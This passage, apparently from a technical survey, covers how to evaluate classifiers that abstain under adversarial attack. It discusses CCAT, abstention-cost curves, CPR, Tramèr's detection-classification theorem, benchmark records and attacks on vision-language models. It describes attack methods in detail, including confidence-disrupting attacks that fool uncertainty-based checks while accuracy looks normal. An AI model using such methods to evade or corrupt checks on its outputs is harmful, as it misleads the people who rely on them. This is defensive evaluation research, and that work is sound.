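The attack must also account for the abstention threshold. A common attack lowers the network's score for the correct label. With ten classes, it might reduce that score to 0.09 and leave the highest-scoring wrong label at 0.15. An ordinary classifier would then give the wrong label, but one that requires a score of at least 0.6 would abstain. Stutz and colleagues therefore searched for the perturbation that gives some wrong label the highest possible score.

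The scoring rule takes the worst case separately for each image. The tester pools the altered versions of the image from every attack and every restart (a new search from a different starting point), and keeps the wrong answer with the highest confidence. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 10 and another breaks images 8 to 15. Neither attack alone breaks more than 10 images, but together they break 15.

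This pooling made a large difference on SVHN, a collection of house-number digits from street photographs. Against Stutz and colleagues' defence, the most successful single run produced an error of 23.6 percent and the next best 13.7 percent, but pooling all the runs raised the error to 39.1 percent. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, pooling raised the error only from 52.1 percent, the best single run, to 56.0 percent. Running one attack once would therefore have greatly overstated the new defence's advantage.

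### Training a classifier to be unsure

The defence is called confidence-calibrated adversarial training, or CCAT. Ordinary adversarial training rewards high confidence on attacked images, whereas CCAT teaches the network to become less confident as the change grows, until every label has the same score at the limit. For a change of size r, the training target gives the correct label a weight of

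λ = (1 − r/ε)¹⁰,

and spreads the remaining weight evenly over all the labels. The aim is that the network will also be unsure about changes larger than any in its training, so that a threshold can catch them.

The next table gives confidence-thresholded robust errors at three perturbation limits. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The training limit is 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 0.03 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. The larger limit is 0.4 for MNIST and 0.06 for the other two. In the last column, the limit applies to the total change across the image instead of the change to each pixel.

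| Dataset | Training | Training limit | Larger limit | Limit on total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 1.7% | 100.0% | 81.5% |
| MNIST | CCAT | 7.4% | 11.9% | 0.3% |
| SVHN | Adversarial training | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% |
| SVHN | CCAT | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% |

The MNIST result at the larger limit is the clearest evidence for the idea. Both networks were trained on changes of up to 0.3, but at 0.4 the attack succeeded on every image against ordinary adversarial training and on only about one in eight against CCAT. CCAT also improved results against attacks with a limit on total change, which were not used in training either network. On CIFAR-10, CCAT gave no useful protection at the larger limit.

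Later tests with a stronger attack found smaller gains. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, trained their own CCAT networks. They attacked these with the main method of Stutz and colleagues, and with a second attack that targeted each wrong label in turn and tried several step sizes. At the larger perturbation limits, switching to the second attack reduced robust accuracy with detection (100 percent minus the robust error) from 62.3 to 9.1 percent on SVHN, from 38.2 to 8.8 percent on CIFAR-10, and from 85.3 to 75.5 percent on MNIST.

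### The cost of abstaining on a slightly changed image

On MNIST, CCAT held up fairly well under the stronger attack, but very small changes could make it abstain on almost every test image. At a limit of 0.4, it abstained on only 1.82 percent of clean test images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50 percent. Yet for 99.30 percent of the test images, Chen and colleagues found a change of at most 0.02, or about 5 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, that made it abstain. Robust error with detection doesn't count these abstentions as errors, because it lets a classifier abstain on any altered image without penalty.

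The training target helps explain the result. With ε = 0.3 and r = 0.02, the weight λ is about 0.50. With ten labels, the target confidence is then 0.50 + 0.50/10, or 0.55. If the network learned its target exactly, it would abstain at any threshold above 0.55.

Whether this matters depends on how much harm an abstention does. Ordinary images rarely triggered one, so a user who isn't under attack would hardly notice. But an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working could do so with almost any image. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that reads speed limit signs and needs human help when it rejects one. A barely visible change could make the car need help at every sign.

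They therefore measure error with two limits. A fraction α of the perturbation limit defines an inner region, in which abstaining counts as a failure. Outside it, abstaining is free up to the full limit. A wrong label is a failure anywhere within the full limit. An image counts towards the error R(α) if either

- some version within αε gets a wrong label or no answer, or
- some version within ε gets a wrong label.

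At α = 0, the classifier has to answer only on the original image, so R(0) is robust error with detection. At α = 1, any abstention within the perturbation limit counts as a failure, so R(1) is standard robust error.

In the 100-image example, suppose that for 12 of the 20 images that the classifier never mislabels, a change within a quarter of the limit makes it abstain. Then R(0) is 20 percent, R(¼) is 20 + 12 = 32 percent, and R(1) is 40 percent. Plotting R(α) for every α gives a curve of robust error. Chen and colleagues usually plot accuracy instead, which is 80, 68 and 60 percent at those three points, and call this the robustness curve.

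### Turning the curve into a single loss

A designer who can say what an abstention costs can reduce the curve to one number. Let a wrong label cost 1, and let the cost of an abstention depend on the size r of the change that caused it. Chen and colleagues use two such costs:

- step cost: 1 if r is at most α₀ε, and 0 beyond that
- ramp cost: (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, which falls from 1 for an unchanged image to 0 at the limit, and falls faster when t is larger

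For each image, the attacker picks the outcome with the highest loss. If no change causes a wrong label, the best choice is the smallest change that causes an abstention, because the loss for abstaining never increases with the size of the change. The total robust loss is the average of these losses over all images. When the loss for abstaining is a step function, the total is R(α₀), the height of the curve at α₀.

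The ramp cost uses the whole curve. Suppose the 12 images first cause an abstention at exactly a quarter of the limit and the other 8 at three-quarters. With t = 1, those abstentions cost 0.75 and 0.25 each. The total for 100 images is

20 × 1 + 12 × 0.75 + 8 × 0.25 = 31,

or an average loss of 31 percent. The area under the curve gives the same answer, since R is 20 percent for the first quarter of the range, 32 percent for the next half and 40 percent for the last quarter. The general formula is

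total robust loss = t × ∫ from 0 to 1 of R(α) · (1 − α)ᵗ⁻¹ dα.

With t = 4, the loss in the example falls to about 24 percent, because abstaining on a moderately changed image adds much less to it. If a tester publishes the curve, each reader can work out the loss for their own application, as they can with a risk-coverage curve for ordinary data.

Both costs depend only on the size of the change. In practice the cost may also depend on the image, since abstaining on a stop sign is worse than abstaining on an advertisement. Chen and colleagues leave that case to future work.

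### Abstaining near the boundary

They also propose a defence called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), which can be added to an existing classifier. CPR abstains if it can find a nearby input that the classifier labels differently. In effect, this creates a band of abstention on each side of the boundary between classes.

Suppose a two-class classifier is right about every clean image, every image lies at least 0.75ε from the boundary, and the classifier abstains in a band that extends 0.25ε to each side. A change of less than 0.5ε leaves the image outside the band, so the classifier still answers correctly. A change of ε, the full limit, can carry the image at most 0.25ε past the boundary, which is still within the band, so the classifier makes no confident errors. Without the band, an attacker could cause an error on every image less than ε from the boundary.

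A wider band stops larger attacks but makes the classifier abstain on smaller changes. Chen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no classifier can avoid this trade-off. Their result extends a 2022 theorem by Florian Tramèr that relates detecting attacks to classifying them.

A real network has no formula for the distance to its decision boundary, so CPR runs its own short attack on each input, with 10 or 20 steps. This makes every answer much slower. It also lets an attacker look for a misclassified input on which CPR's short attack fails to find a different label. Chen and colleagues included attacks that search for such inputs. They ran one set of attacks to cause abstentions within αε and another to cause confident errors within ε, and counted an image as a failure if any attack succeeded.

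The next table gives their MNIST results as total robust losses. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also encourages similar outputs for the original and altered images. CPR here uses a network with ordinary adversarial training. All three methods used a limit of 0.3 in training.

| Method | Test limit | Abstaining on any change is free | Abstaining within 5% of the limit counts | Ramp cost, t = 1 |
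|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.3 | 16.8% | 92.6% | 97.2% |
| TRADES with a confidence threshold | 0.3 | 6.0% | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| CPR | 0.3 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 29.5% |
| CCAT | 0.4 | 24.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| TRADES with a confidence threshold | 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CPR | 0.4 | 9.6% | 9.7% | 34.0% |

At a limit of 0.4, CPR is clearly the best of the three under every cost. At 0.3, CPR has the lowest loss if abstentions are not penalized, but under the ramp cost its loss is three times that of TRADES, because CPR abstains on large changes that TRADES labels correctly. Reporting only robust error with detection would hide this reversal.

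Abstention can improve one of the two standard measures while worsening the other. Without abstention, the TRADES network had an error of 10.7 percent on both measures at a limit of 0.3. Adding CPR lowered robust error with detection to 4.2 percent. But it raised standard robust error to at least 99.6 percent, because nearly every image had some change within the limit that made the classifier abstain.

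On harder images the gains were modest. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, at the common perturbation limit of 8/255, the robust error with detection was 51.3 percent without abstention, 50.0 percent with a confidence threshold and 42.9 percent with CPR. Both abstention methods also rejected about 9.6 percent of clean images. At 16/255, the error with CPR was still 78.1 percent.

### Which attacked images to reject

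Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* that adversarially trained networks label more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. A detector that rejected every attacked image would therefore discard many correct answers. They argue that a classifier should instead abstain when its answer would be wrong, whether or not anyone has altered the image.

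One evaluation sets the threshold so that the classifier rejects at most 5 percent of the examples it labels correctly, then measures accuracy on all the examples it accepts. For one network with adversarial training, accuracy on attacked images was 53.6 percent without abstention and 57.2 percent with a confidence threshold. Ranking the images by the score that the network gave to the true label raised accuracy to 88.8 percent. That score can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the true label, but the gap shows how much a better confidence score could help.

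Pang and colleagues trained a second output to predict the ideal score. Chen and colleagues later tested this method at 8 steps on CIFAR-10 and measured a robust accuracy with detection of 48.8 percent. Ordinary adversarial training with a plain confidence threshold reached 50.0 percent, so the extra output gave no advantage under those attacks.

### When better robustness comes with worse confidence scores

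Methods that make a network harder to fool don't necessarily improve its confidence scores. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared six existing training methods and one of their own in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, a benchmark published in July. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and versions of both with noise, blur and other common damage. They trained two sizes of network with four ways of varying the training images, and repeated each combination three times.

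The main attack was AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, which could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The main measure of abstention was AUGRC, the share of inputs that are confident errors, averaged over all levels of coverage.

The next table gives results for the larger network on CIFAR-10 with one type of image variation, blanking out part of each training image. TRADES-AWP adds small changes to the network's weights during training. IKL-AT uses a different measure of how far an attack shifts the network's output. EV-AT is the method that Sournac and colleagues propose. AUROC_f is the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

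| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AUROC_f under AutoAttack | AUGRC under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.4% | 52.1% | 0.971 | 12.2% |
| TRADES-AWP | 85.4% | 56.4% | 0.932 | 11.2% |
| IKL-AT | 82.7% | 55.9% | 0.903 | 12.1% |
| EV-AT | 87.4% | 56.5% | 0.961 | 10.4% |

IKL-AT correctly labels almost 4 percentage points more of the attacked images than ordinary adversarial training, but its AUGRC is nearly the same because its confidence scores are worse at separating errors from correct answers. The chance that an error gets a higher confidence score than a correct answer is 9.7 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for ordinary adversarial training. If IKL-AT had ranked its answers as well as ordinary adversarial training did, its AUGRC would have been about 10.5 percent.

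The same pattern appears in the averages over clean and attacked images and over all four types of image variation. IKL-AT is more accurate than ordinary adversarial training (69.9 against 68.1 percent) but has a worse AUGRC (8.00 against 7.85 percent). TRADES-AWP has the best balance among the existing methods, with an accuracy of 70.3 percent and an AUGRC of 7.68 percent.

These methods would still have to abstain on most attacked images to keep errors low. With another type of image variation and a maximum risk of 5 percent, TRADES-AWP could classify 26 percent of the attacked images and IKL-AT 23 percent.

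### The proposed method

EV-AT trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each label. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the label probabilities. With three labels and evidence of 8, 1 and 0, the adjusted amounts are 9, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 75, 17 and 8 percent. During training, a search finds the permitted change to the image that shifts the logarithms of these adjusted amounts the most. Training penalises errors on the clean image and the size of that shift. This is meant to keep the label and the confidence stable under attack.

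On CIFAR-10, EV-AT averaged 71.8 percent accuracy and 6.52 percent AUGRC, better than every existing method on both. But clean images have half the weight in these averages, and much of the accuracy gain comes from them. With the most basic image variation, EV-AT labelled 55.4 percent of attacked images correctly, compared with 56.2 percent for IKL-AT, while its clean accuracy was 3 points higher. EV-AT still had the lowest AUGRC on attacked images, at 10.7 percent.

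EV-AT's advantage is also less consistent on CIFAR-100. With the basic image variation, IKL-AT did better on attacked images in both accuracy (30.8 against 27.8 percent) and AUGRC (24.6 against 26.3 percent). With part of each training image blanked out, EV-AT was ahead on both averages.

More generally, AutoAttack isn't designed for classifiers that abstain. It stops working on an image once it finds any wrong label, even one with such low confidence that the classifier would abstain. Sournac and colleagues also ran PGD-100, which takes 100 small steps to increase the network's loss on each image. It caused fewer errors than AutoAttack but gave worse AUGRC values, which means its errors had higher confidence relative to the correct answers.

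For ordinary adversarial training with partly blanked images, AUGRC was 12.2 percent under AutoAttack and 15.5 percent under PGD-100. EV-AT's lead over TRADES-AWP was about 0.8 percentage points under AutoAttack and 0.3 under PGD-100, where both methods used the same type of confidence score. Stutz and colleagues used an attack that searches for the most confident wrong answer. Neither AutoAttack nor PGD-100 did this, so the AUGRC of all these methods could be even worse under an attack like theirs.

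## Checking whether a robustness claim is credible

Any attack gives only a lower bound on a classifier's true error, so a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that later work showed to be less robust than reported. Testers usually can't compute the true error of a large network exactly, because the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the network grows.

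Few readers can rerun the attacks themselves, but they can check how the tester ran them and whether the results are consistent.

### Wrong label and acceptance together

The first check is whether the attack searched for wrong answers that the classifier would accept, as Stutz and colleagues did. An attack that searches only for a wrong label often stops at one with low confidence, which the abstention rule then rejects.

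*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence, including its rule for abstaining, and describes tests without them as "of very limited utility". Evaluators of an abstaining classifier should therefore state what quantity the attack tried to increase. If it was only the error of the underlying network, the result is little evidence about the abstention rule.

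### Hardness inversion

A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so giving an attacker more freedom should never reduce the damage. An attacker with a full copy of the network should do at least as well as one who can only submit queries, and an attacker who will accept any wrong label should do at least as well as one who needs a particular label. The same holds for an attacker with a larger perturbation limit. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for published results in which the stronger attacker does worse. In these cases the stronger attacker's search has failed, and the true error is at least as high as the worst result in the table.

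*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports that, for the defences CAAA and SODEF, attacks that only queried the classifier did more damage than AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack also uses the network's internals.

### Hidden gradients

Most strong attacks follow the network's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. A defence can flatten or scramble the gradient without removing any errors, as the contest's "uninteresting" defence did with rounding and noise. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can be hard to spot in the design. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with extra layers in front that still let gradients be calculated normally. The networks scored about 80 to 90 percent under a standard gradient attack, but other attacks could break them completely.

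Signs of hidden gradients include hardness inversion, a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack, and accuracy that stays well above zero as the perturbation limit becomes very large. Accuracy should reach zero because, with a large enough limit, an attacker can replace a picture of a bird with a clear picture of a bicycle, and a test that keeps the original label will count the answer "bicycle" as an error. This check also works for abstaining classifiers, since they should accept the clear picture.

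A tester can also test the attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes modifying the defended network so that an adversarial example is certain to exist within the limit, then running the same attack on it. If the attack can't find an example there, its failure against the original network is little evidence of robustness. The tester starts with the hardest version of this task and makes it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. Random guessing should still do much worse at that setting, or the task is too easy to reveal a weak attack. An attack that passes may still be too weak for the original network.

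### Held-out attacks

Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's network produces another distribution of inputs. A designer can train the classifier to recognise samples from that distribution. High accuracy on more samples from the same procedure is then ordinary test accuracy, and an attacker can evade the defence by changing the procedure.

The tester should include some kinds of attack that the designer didn't use to train the classifier or set its abstention threshold. Running the same search from a new random start doesn't count as a new kind of attack. If the designer trained on small pixel changes, the held-out attacks might be rotations, recoloured images or new photographs. A report should list which attacks the designer had seen, because a result against unseen kinds is much stronger evidence.

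### Attacks that change only the confidence score

An attacker can defeat an abstention rule without changing any label. The strict bird-or-bicycle threshold stopped 26 of the classifier's 30 errors on ordinary images. If an attacker raises the scores of those 26 wrong answers above the threshold, all 30 errors get through. The attacker can also lower the scores of correct answers so that the classifier abstains on them.

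Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, built an attack that disrupts a classifier's uncertainty estimates. It moves correctly classified images towards the class boundary and misclassified ones away from it, and shrinks any change that would alter the predicted label. Accuracy stays the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy will see nothing wrong.

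They tested it on EfficientNetB0, an image classifier that gets 77.67 percent of ImageNet photographs right. With full access to the network and changes of at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or little more than one step out of 255, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) rose from 0.069 to 0.553. The worst possible value for a classifier with error rate e, where every error outranks every correct answer, is

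e(1 − ln e) = 0.2233 × (1 + 1.499) ≈ 0.558.

The attack almost completely reversed the ranking, so nearly all of the most confident fifth of answers were wrong. With the same limit, an attacker who had no access to the network and prepared the changes on ten other networks raised the AURC to 0.185.

Training a network to abstain didn't protect it from the attack. SelectiveNet, which has a separate output that decides whether to answer, had an error rate of 0.67 percent among accepted answers on CIFAR-10, at 77.8 percent coverage. The attack raised this to 8.29 percent at the same coverage. The network's overall error rate was 6.46 percent, so the highest possible value was 6.46/77.8, or 8.30 percent. Nearly every error was now among the accepted answers, and a user would have had a lower error rate by accepting all the answers. Galil and El-Yaniv also found that standard adversarial training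 gave no significant protection.

The paper's own results include a hardness inversion. For one network at coverage above 60 percent, a perturbation limit of 0.005 did more harm than a limit of 0.05. This suggests that the attack's single step is too large and that several smaller steps would do more damage, so even these figures may understate the problem.

This attack has no effect on robust error with detection. If the classifier answers correctly on the original image, the attack can only make it abstain, which the measure permits. If the classifier answers wrongly or abstains on the original, the image already counts as a failure. Selective risk and coverage under attack do reflect its effects, so a report needs them as well. An unrestricted attacker can also use this attack to create a confident error by raising the score of a rejected wrong answer above the threshold.

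The attack is limited in practice because the attacker has to know which answers are correct, though a second accurate classifier could supply a good guess. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes a later variant by Obadinma and colleagues that gives each input a random confidence target, which does less damage but is harder to notice.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, applied the idea to models that answer questions about pictures in free text. They changed only the image, by at most 8 steps out of 255, and required the full answer to stay identical, character for character. They tested all 84 combinations of seven confidence scores, four open models and three sets of questions. Before the attack, the median chance that a correct answer outranked a wrong one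 (AUROC_f) was between 0.72 and 0.83. An attacker who knew which answers were correct pushed AUROC_f below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations, and usually below 0.1.

For two of the scores, the evaluation also included an attacker who didn't know the correct answers and treated high confidence as a sign that an answer was correct. AUROC_f still fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. In a test of a threshold that accepted 10 percent of wrong answers on clean images, the attack caused up to 84.8 percent of the rejected wrong answers to be accepted. A separate model that checked the answers was robust only when the attacker had no access to it.

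### Tramèr's theorem

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) offers a check that doesn't require running any attack. The check converts a robustness claim about an abstaining classifier, which Tramèr calls a detector, into a claim about a classifier that always answers. Researchers have tested classifiers that always answer for much longer, so readers can compare the converted claim with past results.

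Suppose a detector has a robust error with detection of β at distance ε, meaning that it may abstain on altered images but not on originals. The theorem states that someone can use it to build a classifier that always answers and has a standard robust error of at most β at distance ε/2. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, output that label.
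2. If it abstains, search every input within ε/2 for one that the detector does label, and output that label.
3. If no such input exists, pick a label at random.

The proof is short. Take a test image x on which the detector succeeds, so it labels x correctly and gives no wrong label to anything within ε of x. An attacker changes x into x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector labels x̂, the label is correct because x̂ is within ε of x. If it abstains, the search in step 2 must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector labels x. The search may find some other input x′ first, but the distance d between x and x′ satisfies

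d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so the detector's label for x′ is also correct. The new classifier therefore succeeds at ε/2 on every image where the detector succeeds at ε. A similar argument in coding theory shows that a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by abstaining whenever the classifier gives a different label to some point within ε/2 of the input. Suppose the classifier is robust on x, and an attacker moves x by up to ε to x̂. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it correctly. It is also within ε/2 of x̂, so if the detector answers at all, its answer must match that correct label. This argument requires a halfway point, which exists for the usual distances between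 images. Chen and colleagues' defence, which abstains near the class boundary, uses a fast approximation of the search for nearby points with different labels.

On clean images, the converse guarantees a correct answer only where the original classifier is robust. A classifier with 75 percent robust accuracy could therefore become a detector that abstains on a quarter of clean images.

### Applying the theorem to published detectors

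Tramèr considers a detector claimed to be 90 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255, counting permitted abstentions as successes. The theorem then implies a classifier with 90 percent accuracy at 4/255 and no abstentions. The best such classifier trained without extra data reached about 79 percent at the time. The detector's designer would therefore be claiming a large advance in ordinary classification, probably without realising it.

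The best robust accuracy on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for such classifiers, is currently 75.28 percent on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. This is the right comparison for a detection claim at 16/255. It doesn't settle the 90 percent example, because the leading classifier's accuracy at 4/255 must lie between 75.28 percent and its clean accuracy of 93.6 percent, and someone would have to measure it to find out where.

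Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors and judged that 12 implied results far beyond the state of the art. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, Tramèr added them to get a cautious estimate. One CIFAR-10 detector, by Raghuram and colleagues, misclassified 5 percent of clean images, rejected up to 20 percent of clean images and missed up to 19 percent of attacks. Together, these rates leave an accuracy of at least 56 percent at a limit of 4.0 on the total change. The best known classifier at a limit of 2.0 had an accuracy of 10 percent.

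The same detector's results on handwritten digits were even less plausible. The perturbation limit was larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often have replaced one with the other. Yet the claimed accuracy was at least 74 percent. Other gaps were smaller, and "far beyond" overstates the one for an ImageNet detector, which had 7 percent against a record of 5. Most of the 14 designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, which explains many of the high scores.

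### What the theorem can't show

The classifier in the theorem would be far too slow to use, because step 2 searches a huge set of images. A detector's claim could therefore be true even if nobody can build an equally good practical classifier. Tramèr doubts that this explains the gaps. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and there is evidence that a shortage of data limits robustness more than a shortage of computing power. For example, adversarial training reaches 100 percent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but fails on new ones.

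Mathematically proven results, which weak attacks can't inflate, fit this view. The best proven classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39 percent robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 4/255, and the best proven detector had 37 percent at 8/255. Abstention therefore seems to about double the perturbation limit at which a classifier can reach similar accuracy. This benefit is real but much smaller than many published claims.

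A claim that passes the check may still be false, so the check doesn't replace an adaptive attack. The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality and a clean starting image that the detector labels correctly. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't obey that inequality. Unrestricted attacks have no defined distance or starting image, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether a classifier could avoid confident errors on every unambiguous input.

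### Image classifiers in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 robust classifiers on RobustBench with undefended ones. The table shows the most robust entry for each dataset. The perturbation limit applies to each pixel.

| Dataset | Limit | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy | Best undefended clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.60% | 99.50% |
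| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

All three records date from 2024, as do the newest entries on the leaderboard. They come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which took already robust networks and replaced internal values close to their average with the average itself. This step has a gradient of zero in that range, so the check for hidden gradients applies. On CIFAR-10 the step raised accuracy from 73.71 to 75.28 percent, so if the gain were not real, the record would fall by only 1.57 points, back to 73.71.

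These classifiers always answer, so the table gives standard robust accuracy. It also shows how much robustness reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The leading CIFAR-10 classifier gets 6.4 percent of them wrong, compared with 0.5 percent for the best undefended one. An attacker who submits ordinary images at random would need about 16 tries on average to find an error in the robust classifier and 200 in the undefended one.

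Perfect scores may be impossible under this kind of test. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes and predicted that accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would level off near 90 percent. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. In a small study, they estimated that people also score about 90 percent, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. If a classifier that never abstains is reported to score well above 90 percent, that is a reason to doubt that the attack was strong enough.

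### Vision-language models in 2026

Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt, and most reply in text. The recent tests cover open models, and the largest in the three benchmarks that report model sizes has 30 billion parameters, so the tests don't show how the leading commercial systems would perform.

Small changes to an image easily disrupt vision language models. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four such models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, changing each pixel by at most 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255. In 93 to 99.8 percent of cases, the model's description no longer matched the one it gave for the original image. Making a model describe a particular unrelated image worked in only 2 to 41 percent of cases.

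The 2 percent figure is for Phi-3.5-Vision, which Zini and colleagues call highly robust to such targeted attacks. But when they raised the limit from 0.05 to 0.20, the success rate fell from 2.0 to 1.6 percent, which looks like a hardness inversion. The drop is within the variation between runs, but the lack of any gain suggests that the search got stuck, and the model may be much easier to steer than it looks.

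Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) altered images in 133 ways, such as blur, fog and rotation. On a multiple-choice test, nine models scored 85 to 91 percent with the original images. The worst alteration for each model lowered its score by 26 to 34 percentage points. How bad an image looked to a person did not reliably predict how much scores fell. A mild effect like looking through textured glass lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. Most mild alterations lowered scores by a point or less, but an attacker who can choose the alteration would choose the worst one.

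In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on natural images and on realistic generated ones. CLIP, an older model that matches pictures to captions, chose the correct animal out of ten for only 38.25 percent of pictures generated from odd descriptions, such as green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day. The researchers had searched for descriptions that caused errors and used CLIP to keep the pictures close to the intended animal, so a panel of people might reject some of the pictures.

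Versions of CLIP trained to resist small pixel changes did worse than standard CLIP on natural images, but a tester who used only small pixel changes would have ranked them higher. They scored 34.17 percent on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because an earlier network got them wrong, where people score about 90 percent, and 31.6 percent on photographs of objects with misleading written labels attached. SigLIP2, a newer model of the same general type, did best overall without being trained to resist pixel changes.

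## What can be proved without a limit on the attacker's inputs

Guarantees for ordinary data assume that future inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. Without that assumption, a fixed classifier that makes even one confident error can have an error rate of 100 percent. At its strict threshold, the bird-or-bicycle classifier got 4 of 1,000 ordinary photographs wrong. An attacker who finds one of those four can submit it repeatedly, and the classifier will get it wrong every time. A stricter threshold prevents this only if it removes every error, which can mean abstaining on nearly everything.

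*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by letting the learner look at the inputs before it decides which ones to answer. One photograph may look harmless, but 1,000 near-copies in a day's uploads are suspicious. Even without an attacker, a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may not flag any single COVID-19 scan as unusual, but a dense cluster of similar new scans would stand out.

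### Abstaining after seeing the test inputs

In their main setting, events happen in this order:

1. The learner trains an ordinary classifier h on n labelled examples from a distribution P.
2. Nature draws n test inputs from P.
3. An attacker who knows the training data, the correct labelling rule, h and the learner's algorithm replaces any number of these test inputs with anything at all.
4. The learner sees the resulting batch without labels and chooses where to abstain. Everywhere else it gives h's label.

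The learner should make few confident errors on the batch and rarely abstain on natural inputs. Abstaining on the attacker's replacements carries no penalty, as in the 2018 contest proposal.

A second version covers future inputs as well as the batch. The test inputs come from a distribution Q, which can differ from P in any way, so researchers call this PQ learning. A PQ learner must ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

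abstention rate on P + error rate on Q ≤ ε.

The error rate here is generalized risk.

The guarantee limits abstentions on P because no useful limit on abstentions on Q is possible in general. If no test input resembles the training data, the learner should abstain on every one. The abstention rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of inputs under P and Q.

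That limit can be much too pessimistic. Suppose the training data contain 100 species of mushroom in equal numbers, and the test inputs contain ten species in equal numbers, nine of which are in the training data. The distance is 0.91, but the learner needs to abstain only on the new species, a tenth of the test inputs.

### Finding an interval on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the correct label is "positive" inside some unknown interval and "negative" outside it. The training data contain negative examples at 1 and 9 and positive examples at 3, 4 and 6, so the interval must begin between 1 and 3 and end between 6 and 9. If the learner abstains in those two gaps, answers "positive" from 3 to 6 and answers "negative" everywhere else, it will never make an error, whatever the attacker submits.

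If all the training examples are negative, a short positive interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training numbers. To rule out errors, the learner would have to abstain on every unseen number. It can abstain less if it receives the test inputs as a batch. Suppose the batch has 1,000 numbers and 10 errors are acceptable. The learner abstains in every gap that holds more than 10 test numbers and answers "negative" elsewhere. The true interval contains no training number, so it lies inside a single gap, where the learner either abstains or makes at most 10 errors.

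An attacker who repeats one positive number 500 times puts 500 test numbers into one gap, so the learner abstains there. The learner rarely abstains on ordinary inputs, because a gap with no training numbers seldom holds many ordinary test numbers.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Rejectron, the algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, extends this strategy to any class of rules. It assumes that the class contains the correct rule. For a chosen error rate ε, it works as follows:

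1. Train h on the labelled examples, so that h gets all of them right.
2. Among the rules in the class that agree with h on every training example, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs that the learner would still answer.
3. If c disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch, abstain from now on wherever the two disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and give h's label on all remaining inputs.

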